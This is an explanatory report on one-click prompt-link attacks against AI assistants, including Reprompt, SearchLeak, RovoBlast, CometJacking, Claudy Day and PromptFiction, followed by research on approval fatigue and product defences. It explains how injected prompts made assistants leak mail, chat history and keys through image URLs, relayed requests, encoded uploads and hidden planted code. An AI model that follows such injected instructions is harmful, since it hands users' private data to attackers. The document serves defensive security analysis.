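An attacker can steal data through a prompt link only if their instruction reaches the AI, the AI can access private data, and there is a way to send that data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" for AI agents, and Varonis uses his term in its post on Rovo.

The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Without a way to send data out, for example, the assistant may find a password in the victim's mailbox, but the password appears only on the victim's own screen. A company can therefore stop a theft by blocking any one of the three, though the attacker may still be able to do other harm, such as planting a memory.

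The way in was the same in all four cases: a signed-in user opened a link, and the product sent its prompt automatically. The private data came from whatever the user's session could reach. The way out is less obvious, because no assistant has a button for sending a mailbox to a stranger. Three of the four attacks used the same method as CoSnitch and put the stolen text in a web address on the attacker's server. Suppose an assistant has read in the user's calendar that she sees the dentist on Friday, and then requests this picture:

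`collector.example/dentist-on-friday.png`

The picture doesn't have to exist. The owner of `collector.example` can read about the appointment in the server's log.

Varonis prefers its own three terms, "Enter, Evade, Escape", in which getting past safeguards replaces access to private data. It does so because an assistant may leak data even if it cannot reach the internet itself, as happened in the business version of Copilot. That case also fits Willison's version if "the ability to communicate externally" includes the browser that displays the assistant's answers. Evasion is not always needed, since Varonis got data out of Rovo with almost no effort to get past safeguards. It is simpler to treat safeguards as obstacles that a product may place at the way in, the data or the way out.

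### Reprompt and the instructions outside the link

Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, when a Copilot Personal link with only a `q` parameter still sent its prompt automatically. The attack worked as a conversation between Copilot and the attacker's server:

1. The victim opened the link, and Copilot received the attacker's prompt in the victim's session.
2. Following the prompt, Copilot put a piece of information, such as the user's name, into an address on the attacker's server and opened that address.
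3. The server replied with text that contained another instruction.
4. Copilot followed it, sent the next piece of information to a new address on the same server, and received a further instruction.

In Varonis's example, the server sent replies requesting, in turn, the user's local time, their location, everything Copilot had learned about them, and a summary of their last conversation. Copilot's protection against leaking data in web requests covered only the first request.

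A security team that decoded the link would therefore have seen how the attack began but not what data it stole. The questions were on the server, and the attacker could base each one on the previous answer. Varonis suggests that an attacker who learned the victim's industry could then ask for more sensitive details. Monitoring software on the victim's computer would not have shown what was stolen either, because it recorded only the opening prompt.

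The opening prompt in the link still had to contain the address of the attacker's server and tell Copilot to follow the instructions in the server's replies. Anyone who decoded the link could have seen that it was suspicious, even without knowing what those instructions would be.

Reprompt also combined direct and indirect prompt injection. The opening prompt was direct because it arrived as the user's message, and the later instructions were indirect because they arrived in pages that Copilot fetched. If Copilot had reliably ignored instructions in fetched pages, the attacker would still have got what the opening prompt requested, but nothing more.

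#### What Reprompt took

Varonis emphasises that the attack needed no connectors. The data came from information Copilot already had about the user. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details of specific events from the chat history, and that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

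iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* adds the user's file access history to the list. In Varonis's post, a summary of the files opened that day appears only as an example of what an attacker could request, so it is unclear whether the researchers obtained one.

After the January 2026 patch, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* that the company had released protections against the attack and was adding measures against similar techniques. Microsoft did not say whether the protections stopped links from planting prompts, stopped data from being sent out, or both.

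Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, as Varonis told companies in January. In June, Varonis published another attack that began with the same kind of link and did work on the business version.

### SearchLeak and the trusted relay

The June attack, SearchLeak, targeted Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Microsoft had meant the `q` parameter for search queries, but the search page also followed instructions placed there, so an attacker could use it to access the data. Getting the data out was harder because the assistant could not contact an outside server itself, so the researchers used the victim's browser.

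A web page shows a picture with an image tag, a short piece of HTML that contains the picture's address. When the browser reads the tag, it requests the picture from that address without asking the user. The researchers' prompt made Copilot search the mailbox, take the title of an email, and write an image tag with the title inside the address. Microsoft had two protections against this, and Varonis bypassed both.

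#### Output displayed before it was cleaned

Microsoft's software wrapped Copilot's answers in a code block, which makes a browser display a tag as text instead of acting on it. But the software did this only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot's answers appear on the page bit by bit, so the browser read the image tag and requested the picture before the answer was wrapped.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of an answer before the browser displays it.

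#### A Microsoft service that passed the data on

The other protection was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list for images, so the browser would have blocked the request to it, but Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list.

Bing lets people search with a picture by giving its address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture. The researchers pointed the image tag at this feature and gave it the address of a supposed picture on their own server, with the email's title included in the address. The victim's browser contacted Bing, which the policy allowed, and Bing contacted the researchers' server. The policy restricts only the victim's browser, so it did not block Bing's request. This is a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to make a request for them.

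The attack needed all three weaknesses. If the search page had treated `q` as a plain query, Copilot would not have written the tag. If the software had cleaned the answer in time, the tag would have been harmless text. If Bing had not been on the list or had not fetched the picture, the data could not have been sent out. Two of these are old kinds of web flaw, and a company could easily have judged either one minor before an assistant put an outsider's text on the page.

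#### What the researchers showed and what they inferred

In Varonis's demonstration, the title that reached the researchers' server contained a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes. An attacker who already had the victim's password for another service could use a stolen code to complete the sign-in.

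Varonis also lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. These are examples of what Enterprise Search could find for a user with the right permissions, and the researchers did not report taking any of them. An attack on a junior employee would therefore reach much less data than one on the finance director.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a filter that blocks links to suspicious sites was unlikely to stop it. Varonis advises security teams to check the `q` value for HTML tags and for instructions to put data in image addresses. This check would work better against SearchLeak than against Reprompt, because a SearchLeak link contained the whole attack.

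#### One flaw, three severity ratings

The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates it critical on the company's own scale and scores it 6.5, or medium, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, scored it 7.5, or high, according to a June 2026 report in The Hacker News.

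The two numerical scores differ because of a single entry. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/18/2026* (2026) compares the assessments on eight points, and they agree on seven. Microsoft recorded that the victim has to do something for the attack to work, while NIST recorded that the victim does not, with the explanation "User Interaction not identified". With the other seven entries fixed, the scoring formula comes down to:

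score = 3.60 + 4.57 × *w*

The 3.60 measures the harm, here a serious loss of confidentiality with no damage to the data or the service. The 4.57 reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw. The weight *w* is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 if not. The results are 6.43 and 7.48, which the system rounds up to 6.5 and 7.5.

Microsoft's score fits the attack better because the victim has to open the link. NIST probably relied on the short public description, which doesn't mention a click. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry on the vulnerability-tracking site cvefeed.io, dates NIST's assessment to 8 June, a week before Varonis published the details. The Next Web reported that the database's score was also 6.5, possibly because the database had received Microsoft's assessment first.

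Microsoft had fully repaired the flaw on its own servers when it published the advisory, so customers had nothing to install.

### RovoBlast and an assistant with wide access

Rovo is the AI assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira for tracking tasks, Confluence for internal documents and Bitbucket for code. Varonis presented RovoBlast, an attack on Rovo, at DEF CON, a hacker conference, on 7 August 2026. A link with a `rovoChatPrompt` parameter sent its prompt to Rovo in the victim's session without a warning or label.

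To find out what such a prompt could reach, the researchers asked Rovo. It listed Atlassian's own products along with Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files and archives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that Atlassian offers connectors for more than 50 platforms.

The researchers tested part of this list and extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared files, so one click on an Atlassian link could expose documents that a company stores with another supplier.

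The victim's own permissions still limit what an attacker can steal. The researchers showed a risk to data that the signed-in user could access, but not a way to reach the whole organisation's data (The Hacker News, 2026).

#### Two ways out

According to Varonis, stolen data could leave through ResearchAgent, a tool built into Rovo that researches the public web and can visit a series of websites without further input from the user. A prompt could have Rovo collect internal documents, convert them into another form and send them to an outside site in one run. The user would see few signs of this, and the record of the run would look much like ordinary research.

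*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker's record of the flaw on Bugcrowd, describes a simpler method. loacker had Rovo request an image from an outside server, with the stolen text in the image's address. In the demonstration, loacker used this method to take a private API key (a password that programs use to access a service) from a Confluence page.

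Rovo therefore seems to have had at least two ways to leak data. Varonis's advice to disable browsing agents that a team does not use is sensible, but following it might not have stopped the image request.

The accounts also differ on how much Rovo resisted, though its safeguards did not prevent the theft in either account. Varonis found Rovo's safeguards against outside prompts "almost non-existent" and usually did not need to get around them. According to the Bugcrowd record, the prompt presented the theft as a harmless task to avoid a refusal.

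#### The repair and Atlassian's account

Loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025. On 6 January 2026, Atlassian's programme accepted the report, gave it the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels and paid $6,000. Atlassian deployed the fix on its own servers on 8 July, eight months after the report, and loacker confirmed that it worked.

According to the Bugcrowd record, Atlassian changed Rovo so that prompt links no longer inject and run an outsider's instructions. The record lists no change to the data Rovo can access or the ways it can send data out, both of which are also useful features.

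Atlassian has published little about the flaw. Its one-line summary on Bugcrowd calls it an information disclosure vulnerability. The company told SecurityWeek that an attack requires a user to "provide untrusted content with a prompt injection to Rovo", compared this to phishing, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. It also said it was working with customers on protective controls.

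This account fits a user who uploads a stranger's document better than one who opens a link. The victim of RovoBlast did not knowingly provide any content. The link led to Atlassian's own website, where Atlassian's software put the attacker's text in the chat and sent it. As in phishing, the attacker has to persuade someone to click, but a phishing page normally also needs the victim to type in a password.

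Varonis considers the risk greater because companies cannot fully uninstall Rovo. The Hacker News reports that Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, but that administrators can block it for individual apps. If a site has several Jira apps, they have to block it in all of them, because Rovo's chat remains available if any of them allows it.

### CometJacking and a disputed report

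Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can read pages and act in the user's accounts. In October 2025 LayerX published CometJacking, an attack that uses a link's query parameters to give this assistant instructions. One parameter contained the prompt, and another, `collection`, pointed the assistant to its memory. LayerX notes that a web page could also redirect the browser to such a link without the victim ever seeing it.

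The data left by a different route than in the other three cases. The assistant wrote and ran a small program that sent it to LayerX's server in the body of a request, which can hold much more text than a web address. Perplexity had checks to stop sensitive data from leaving, but they did not detect the data once the assistant had converted it to base64.

LayerX demonstrated the theft of emails and of calendar invitations, but it is unclear how much email the attack could reach. In its summary, LayerX limits the risk to data the user had already exposed to Comet, such as an email the assistant had helped rewrite. In its description of the test, the assistant opened the connected account and copied all messages. If the summary is right, the attack would affect only people who used the assistant for their email, but if the test description is right, it would affect anyone who had connected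 an account.

#### Perplexity's two replies

Perplexity at first dismissed LayerX's report of 27 August 2025. When the research came out, CyberInsider wrote that Comet's users had no protection against the attack.

Perplexity gave a different account a few days later. In *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025), a spokesperson said that LayerX's report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not responded to requests for clarification. According to the spokesperson, Perplexity later found the problem independently and patched it, and nobody ever exploited it.

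LayerX's post does not mention any requests for clarification, and neither company has published the correspondence, so outsiders cannot tell who caused the misunderstanding. But the patch shows that there was something to repair, which makes Perplexity's original answer hard to defend. Perplexity did not give the date of the patch, but it came no later than 7 October, when Perrigo's article appeared, about a week after Perplexity made Comet free for everyone.

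Perplexity has had a similar disagreement with SquareX, another security company, which showed an attack on Comet that used a malicious browser extension. SecurityWeek reported that Perplexity called the work "fake security research" but took some measures against the attack.

### Reaching the same data without a link

Blocking prompts that arrive through links still leaves other ways to plant instructions. PromptArmor, an AI security company, hid instructions in a file. In its example, a user uploads the file and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, but it also adds what it finds to a web address on the attacker's server and opens that address. The user sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

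PromptArmor found that this worked even with Rovo's web search turned off, because Rovo opens web addresses with a separate function. No one else has publicly confirmed that detail. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, followed up twice, and published on 5 August after receiving only a case number. When The Hacker News checked on 8 August, it could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed the problem. Atlassian's July fix for the link flaw may not have affected the file attack.

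Comet had the same problem. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that helped Perplexity test the browser's security. The auditors developed four prompt injection techniques and used each to send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server. The user only had to ask the assistant to summarise a page the auditors controlled. The audit did not test LayerX's link, but it supports LayerX's broader claim that an outsider's instruction could get email out of Comet.

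Blocking the route by which data leaves would help against instructions planted in links, files and web pages, but it is difficult to do without losing useful features. People want an assistant to open web pages, and any page it opens can receive information through the address. PromptArmor attributes its attack to Rovo's failure to check whether it had built the address itself. With that check, Rovo could still open an address that the user typed or that appears in a search result, but not one that it had just built from the user's documents.

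### Has anyone used these attacks on real victims?

No published evidence shows that an attacker has used any of the four. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported in January that there was no sign of real Reprompt attacks. Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No". Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* shows that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. The disclosures about Rovo report no use against a real organisation, and the source for CometJacking is Perplexity's statement.

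The Rovo flaws' absence from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is weak evidence that attackers never used them. The Hacker News searched the catalogue and found neither flaw, but CISA lists a flaw there only if it has a CVE number, and neither had one. The search would have found nothing even if attackers had used them. The Hacker News also cautions that the lack of evidence of attacks in the two disclosures does not establish that none took place.

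The cvefeed.io entry on SearchLeak mistakenly lists a GitHub project as a public exploit for the flaw. The project is an archive of Chinese technology news digests, which had apparently mentioned the flaw's number.

Victims and their employers would have had little chance of noticing a theft, because the assistant acted under the user's own identity, used access the user had granted, and in SearchLeak's case contacted only Bing. The companies that run the assistants can check more easily, because their servers receive the prompt as part of the URL. They could search their records for old links whose prompts mention outside addresses. Microsoft, Atlassian and Perplexity have not published how they looked for misuse, or how far back their records go.

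A large campaign would probably have come to light, because emailing the same link to thousands of people would have left thousands of copies of a readable prompt in mail systems that security companies scan. A few links sent to carefully chosen people could easily have gone unnoticed. Microsoft's 60-day review of AI links in email does not show whether this happened, because it counted only promotional attempts to influence AI assistants' memory. Those promotional links are still the best-documented use of prompt links on people who had not agreed to it.

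#### The finders' interests

The companies that found these flaws sell protection against this kind of problem. Varonis sells data-security software, and its post on Reprompt ends by offering a product demonstration and a free data risk assessment. LayerX's chief executive told The Hacker News (2025) that organisations must "urgently evaluate controls" against malicious prompts to AI browsers. LayerX sells browser security, so it would benefit if organisations followed this advice.

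The security companies' commercial interest is a better reason to be careful with their descriptions of the possible damage than to doubt that the flaws existed. Microsoft, Atlassian and Perplexity all made repairs, and they had no interest in inventing faults in their own products. Atlassian also paid for the report. Varonis introduced Reprompt as a way to steal users' "darkest secrets", but its demonstration took a name, a location and some details of past chats.

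The table below covers links that sent their prompts automatically when opened. It leaves out Claudy Day and PromptFiction, two attacks in which the user had a chance to read the prompt before it was sent.

| Attack and product | What the link did | Data within reach | Repair | Known real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Made Copilot take further instructions from the attacker's server | Name, location, saved memory and chat history | Microsoft, by 13 January 2026 | None |
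| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Made the search page follow instructions and send data out through Bing | Work email, calendar, and SharePoint and OneDrive files | Microsoft, by 4 June 2026 | None; Microsoft recorded no exploitation |
| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Made Rovo collect documents and send them to an outside site | Jira, Confluence and connected services such as SharePoint and Outlook | Atlassian, 8 July 2026 | None |
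| CometJacking, Perplexity Comet | Made the browser's assistant encode personal data and send it out | Assistant's memory, and connected email and calendar | Perplexity, by 7 October 2025 by its own account | None; Perplexity denies any exploitation |

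## When reading the prompt before sending fails to protect

A prompt link that only fills the chat box leaves the decision to the user. That decision protects the user only if four conditions hold:

- The user can see the whole prompt.
- The user knows that it came from outside.
- The user understands what it will make the assistant do.
- The user can refuse before anything happens.

In 2026 the security company Oasis Security published two attacks on Anthropic's Claude. In Claudy Day, the chat box hid part of the prompt. In PromptFiction, the app sent the prompt before the user could refuse.

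### Claudy Day and the text missing from the box

A link to claude.ai with a `q` parameter filled the chat box, and Claude received nothing until the user pressed Enter. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) showed that the box could hide part of the prompt. It did not display certain HTML tags, but Claude still received them. A tag can hold extra text inside its angle brackets, normally for settings, so an attacker could hide a sentence there.

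In Luz's harmless example, the hidden sentence asked for jokes:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| What the user saw in the box | "summarize the news" |
| What Claude received | A request for ten jokes about horses, followed by "summarize the news" |

A user who read every visible word before sending would have seen only three words of a longer message. The hidden part appeared in the conversation after sending, so an attentive user could have noticed it then, but Claude might already have acted on it.

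Luz also showed that a hidden prompt could steal data from a Claude account with no connectors. Claude can run code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that can reach only a few outside addresses, and one of these was Anthropic's service for programmers, which lets customers store files. The hidden prompt included a key to the attacker's account on that service. It made Claude find an old conversation about the user's health, save part of it as a file and upload the file to that account.

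#### Delivery through a search advert

The victim still had to open the link, and Luz found a way to make it look like an ordinary search result. The claude.com website had an open redirect, an address that forwards visitors to any site named in the link. Google requires the site displayed in an advert to match the host in the advert's link, so an advert linking to this redirect could display claude.com while sending visitors to the claude.ai link with the hidden text.

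Advertisers can choose their audience by location, profession or an uploaded list of email addresses, so an attacker could have aimed the advert at particular people. Luz published screenshots of the settings and previews for such adverts, but no results from a live campaign. Someone who had only searched for Claude might have wondered why the chat box already contained a request.

#### What Anthropic repaired

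| Part of the attack | Status |
|---|---|
| Text hidden in the chat box | Fixed by 18 March 2026, when Luz published the report |
| Redirect on claude.com | Unfinished in March, fixed by July |
| Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Unfinished in March, no repair reported by July |

Oasis does not say exactly when the redirect was fixed. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary updated on 27 May, still described the remaining fixes as under way, though that sentence may predate the update. Oasis's July report on PromptFiction describes the upload in the present tense, so the upload may still have worked then.

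Luz recommends removing HTML tags from any text that arrives in a link. Oasis does not describe how Anthropic fixed the hidden text.

### PromptFiction and the missing review step

Claude's desktop app sent the prompt in a `claude://` link as soon as the link opened, according to Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* (July 2026). PromptFiction therefore belongs with automatic attacks such as Reprompt and RovoBlast, because the user had no chance to review the prompt. People used to Claude's website would have been misled, since the same parameter there only filled in the prompt and left the user to send it.

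The prompt appeared in the conversation after the app had sent it, but the app showed only the opening lines of long messages, with a "show more" control for the rest. The researchers began their prompt with a long request for a picture made of keyboard characters and put the hostile instructions after it, where they would be hidden. The user would see the request for a picture and then the picture.

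#### An instruction that waited

Part of the hidden text was a rule for any program Claude wrote later in the same conversation, with an instruction to do nothing yet. When the user asked for a small program, Claude included code in it that would connect the user's computer to the attacker's when the program ran. This could have let the attacker run commands on the user's computer.

The attack needed an extension that lets Claude read and change files on the user's computer. Depending on the settings, the app might ask permission before writing a file. The user could have refused, but the request would not have looked suspicious, because the user had just asked for the file and nothing in the request showed that an outsider had influenced the file's contents.

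A user without the extension was also at risk, because the link could still make Claude upload old conversations by the method used in Claudy Day.

#### The repair

Anthropic fixed the automatic sending in Claude Desktop version 1.1.2321. The app now fills the box and waits for the user to send the prompt. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) advises users to update to that version or later. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw to Anthropic, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find.

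The fix gives users a chance to read the prompt, but a prompt at the app's length limit takes about ten minutes to read. A long prompt can also run past the edge of the box. When a link opens Claude Code with a prompt longer than 1,000 characters, Anthropic shows the character count and tells the user to scroll through the whole prompt.

### Knowing the source and the consequences

Claude Code also shows the line "Prompt from an external link" below the input box until the user sends or clears the text. The line doesn't identify who wrote the prompt, and it appears for a colleague's prompt as well as an attacker's.

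Even a user who knows a stranger wrote the prompt may not be able to tell what it will do, because the hostile instructions may be outside the prompt, as with Tenable's summary link and Reprompt.

Approval prompts in AI tools have a similar weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a short command that runs a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the tool was set to approve actions automatically. Some users had chosen this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

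### Visible prompts that people send unread

Suppose that Greenrow's summary button only fills the chat box, with one short sentence asking for the summary and another making the memory request. The reader can see both, and nothing happens until she presses Enter. But she wants the summary and has to press Enter to get it, so she may send the memory request too.

The studies below measured how people respond to warnings, consent dialogs and approval prompts, which interrupt someone trying to do something else, as reviewing a pre-filled prompt does. None of the studies tested prompt links, so they cannot show how many readers would notice the second sentence.

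#### Habits from other dialogs

People respond less strongly to something they meet repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 600 people that tested whether habituation to routine notices carries over to a security warning. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a security warning after the first picture. Others saw it only after dismissing 14 notices about their score, one after each picture.

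People who had seen the score notices had 2.6 times the odds of clicking through a browser permission request that looked much like those notices. In the researchers' model, that is a rise from about 25% of people to about 46%. There was no reliable change for two messages that looked quite different from the notices. People also did not react any faster to a picture of a yellow duck after 14 notices, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

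A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. It concludes that the effect may occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a routine notice. Making the warning look different from routine notices, or require a different response, reduced the effect.

A pre-filled prompt appears in the box where users write their own messages, and they send both with the same key. A regular user may press that key dozens of times a day, and so may send a pre-filled prompt out of habit without reading it closely. Users might pay more attention to a prompt from a link if they had to send it with a separate button.

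Research on consent dialogs supports the same conclusion. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They concluded that people were probably so used to software licence agreements, which they have to accept before they can continue, that they blindly accepted other dialogs too. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary lowered the rate of consent.

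*Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) found that a default button led people to accept cookies for more purposes, and that these people were less able to recall what they had chosen. In a chat box, Enter works much like a default button. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment on cookie banners, found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them towards it. This is weaker evidence, because some people may have read the banner and had no objection.

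#### Approval prompts in AI tools

Programmers who work with AI agents often have to approve individual commands. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

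Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

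Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had a reason to emphasise how badly people did. The testers also had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Even so, 13.6% would need a very large correction to count as good protection.

The same article suggests that people do not treat all requests alike. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan is about the work itself, so users have a reason to read it, and they may reject it because they want something different rather than because it looks unsafe. For similar reasons, a pre-filled prompt might get more attention than the fiftieth permission prompt of the day, especially if it is short.

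People outside the software industry did better when they saw plain descriptions of everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40% of the time (96 of 238). Most (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have considered what each action would do, although the simulation could not harm them and 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue.

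Yan had another group write rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and they mostly chose to be asked each time. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 out of 199 (67%), and wanting to be asked did not make them more likely to refuse.

#### Looking without noticing

Some people check and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the defects. Some made only general checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

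Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested warnings on 303 people who were working with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With a fixed notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed a risk. With a reminder that stayed on the screen, 20% did, and with an alert that interrupted the work, 25% did. The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

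| Task | Noticed a risk with a fixed notice | Noticed a risk with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A person can check a letter's format at a glance but has to compare many details to check an itinerary. By this reasoning, an alert would help more with Greenrow's two sentences than with a prompt of several thousand characters.

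Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the reminders or alerts, because they took these warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. A label on a pre-filled prompt could have the same effect if users assume the product has already checked the text.

### What an imperfect review step still prevents

One argument for keeping even a poor review step is that it stops silent attacks and leaves a trace. It does stop silent attacks. If the product only fills in the prompt box, a hidden redirect of the kind LayerX described achieves nothing until the user presses Enter. A user confused by the unexpected page can safely close it, which was not true of CoSnitch.

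A review step also limits what an attacker can write. An instruction to contact an unknown server, like the one in Reprompt's link, would be visible in the box. The attacker would have to make it look harmless or bury it in long text, and either would make the attack harder.

The protection is also stronger for a large group than for one person. Suppose that each recipient of a hostile link has only a 5% chance of noticing something wrong, the lowest rate in Anthropic's test. If 100 people open the link and judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

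1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If an attacker sends the link to 100 people and each has a 5% chance of noticing a problem with the prompt, anyone who notices could warn the others or report the link to the company. However, about 95 of the 100 would still send the prompt, and those who notice may not report it. An attacker who sends the link to a single finance director faces only a 5% risk that the director will notice.

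The claim about a trace is weaker, because the trace doesn't depend on the review step. A sent prompt normally stays in the conversation whether the user or the product sent it. PromptFiction's did too, though the user had to scroll to see it. The trace is most useful when the damage is reversible. A user who finds Greenrow's request in an old chat can delete the planted memory, but a user who finds a request to upload a private conversation can't undo the upload.

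For links on other websites, the review step adds only one key press for an honest user, so its benefits easily justify it. But it is too weak to be the only protection for a mailbox or a chat history. Luz suggests an assistant should also ask before it uses any tool in response to a conversation's first prompt. Users could approve that request out of habit too, but it would at least show them the action. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, about two thirds refused to let the assistant read their private messages.

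## How products restrict prompt links

A company can block a stranger's prompt in the link's URL, in the chat box, or after the model receives it. Blocking prompts in the URL removes most of the feature. Later controls keep prompt links useful but depend more on the user and the model.

### Removing the parameter

If an assistant's website ignores the `q` parameter, a prompt link opens an empty chat. This prevents both automatic sending and users sending a stranger's text without reading it. This protection fails if the developers miss another parameter that carries text, and it doesn't block instructions in web pages and files.

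When a product stops links from filling the chat box, search shortcuts and "Open in" buttons stop working too. After Copilot made this change, Jeloudev found that each search from the browser took an extra click and asked Microsoft to restore the `q` parameter or document a replacement.

Chrome's `@gemini` shortcut lets people type questions in the address bar without such a parameter, but unlike the `%s` shortcuts that Hunner described, it works with only one assistant.

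At first, the code editor Cursor accepted only links it had generated itself, such as those in its automatic code reviews. In the forum thread *New Deep Link to Trigger Agent Requests*, a user asked for links that any website could fill with a prompt. The reply was that a stranger could write a prompt that downloads a program and runs it. Cursor later accepted outside prompts but added a confirmation step.

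### Filling the box and waiting

Pre-filling stops attacks that finish before the user can react, such as CoSnitch. It doesn't stop hostile prompts that people send without reading or understanding them, and it makes people who search from the address bar press Enter twice.

Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, used to let links send prompts automatically. Developers put the description in a `prompt` parameter and set `autosubmit` to `true`. Lovable now ignores `autosubmit`, so old links still fill in the prompt and attachments but no longer submit them.

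A Lovable link can also name a live web page that the new app should take its layout and content from. The user can read the prompt in the box but can't see any instructions hidden in that page.

### Removing markup and limiting length

Removing HTML tags from a link's text, as Luz recommends, would have removed the hidden sentence in Claudy Day. It would not affect a malicious request written in plain text, and it would break some legitimate prompts. If a programmer's link asks why a `<p>` tag leaves a gap on the page, the question would lose its subject. Displaying tags as ordinary text avoids this problem and still shows the user everything the model will receive.

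Claude Code's links can set the folder in which a session starts. Anthropic's *Launch sessions from links* explains that the tool rejects folder paths containing invisible characters or characters that reverse the direction of text, which can make a path look different from what the software reads. The page describes no similar check for the prompt.

Length limits make it harder to hide an instruction in a long prompt:

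| Product | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5,000 characters | The prompt |
| Cursor | 8,000 characters | The whole encoded link |
| Claude Desktop | Roughly 14,000 characters | The prompt |

Cursor's 8,000-character limit leaves room for an English prompt of about 6,000 characters, because encoding turns each space into three characters. This assumes a space after every five letters. The limit still allows about a thousand words, and a request to remember a company takes one sentence.

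Length limits mainly affect links that carry a whole page of documentation. Claude Desktop cuts off prompts that are too long, which can change their meaning. For example, the cut could remove a final instruction not to alter any files. Refusing the link would be safer than sending the shortened prompt.

Replit, an online programming service, has developers compress the prompt so that the link stays within browsers' length limits. A person who hovers over the link sees unreadable characters instead of the prompt. A security team's keyword search would also miss the prompt if it decoded only percent-encoding, as Microsoft's queries do.

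### Checking where the click came from

The address alone does not show a server whether the user typed it or clicked a stranger's link. The browser has more information, and it passes some of it on in the Sec-Fetch-Site header. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a draft from a body that sets web standards, defines four values. MDN's *Fetch metadata* gives the examples in this table, which assume that the user is on a page at `books.example.org`:

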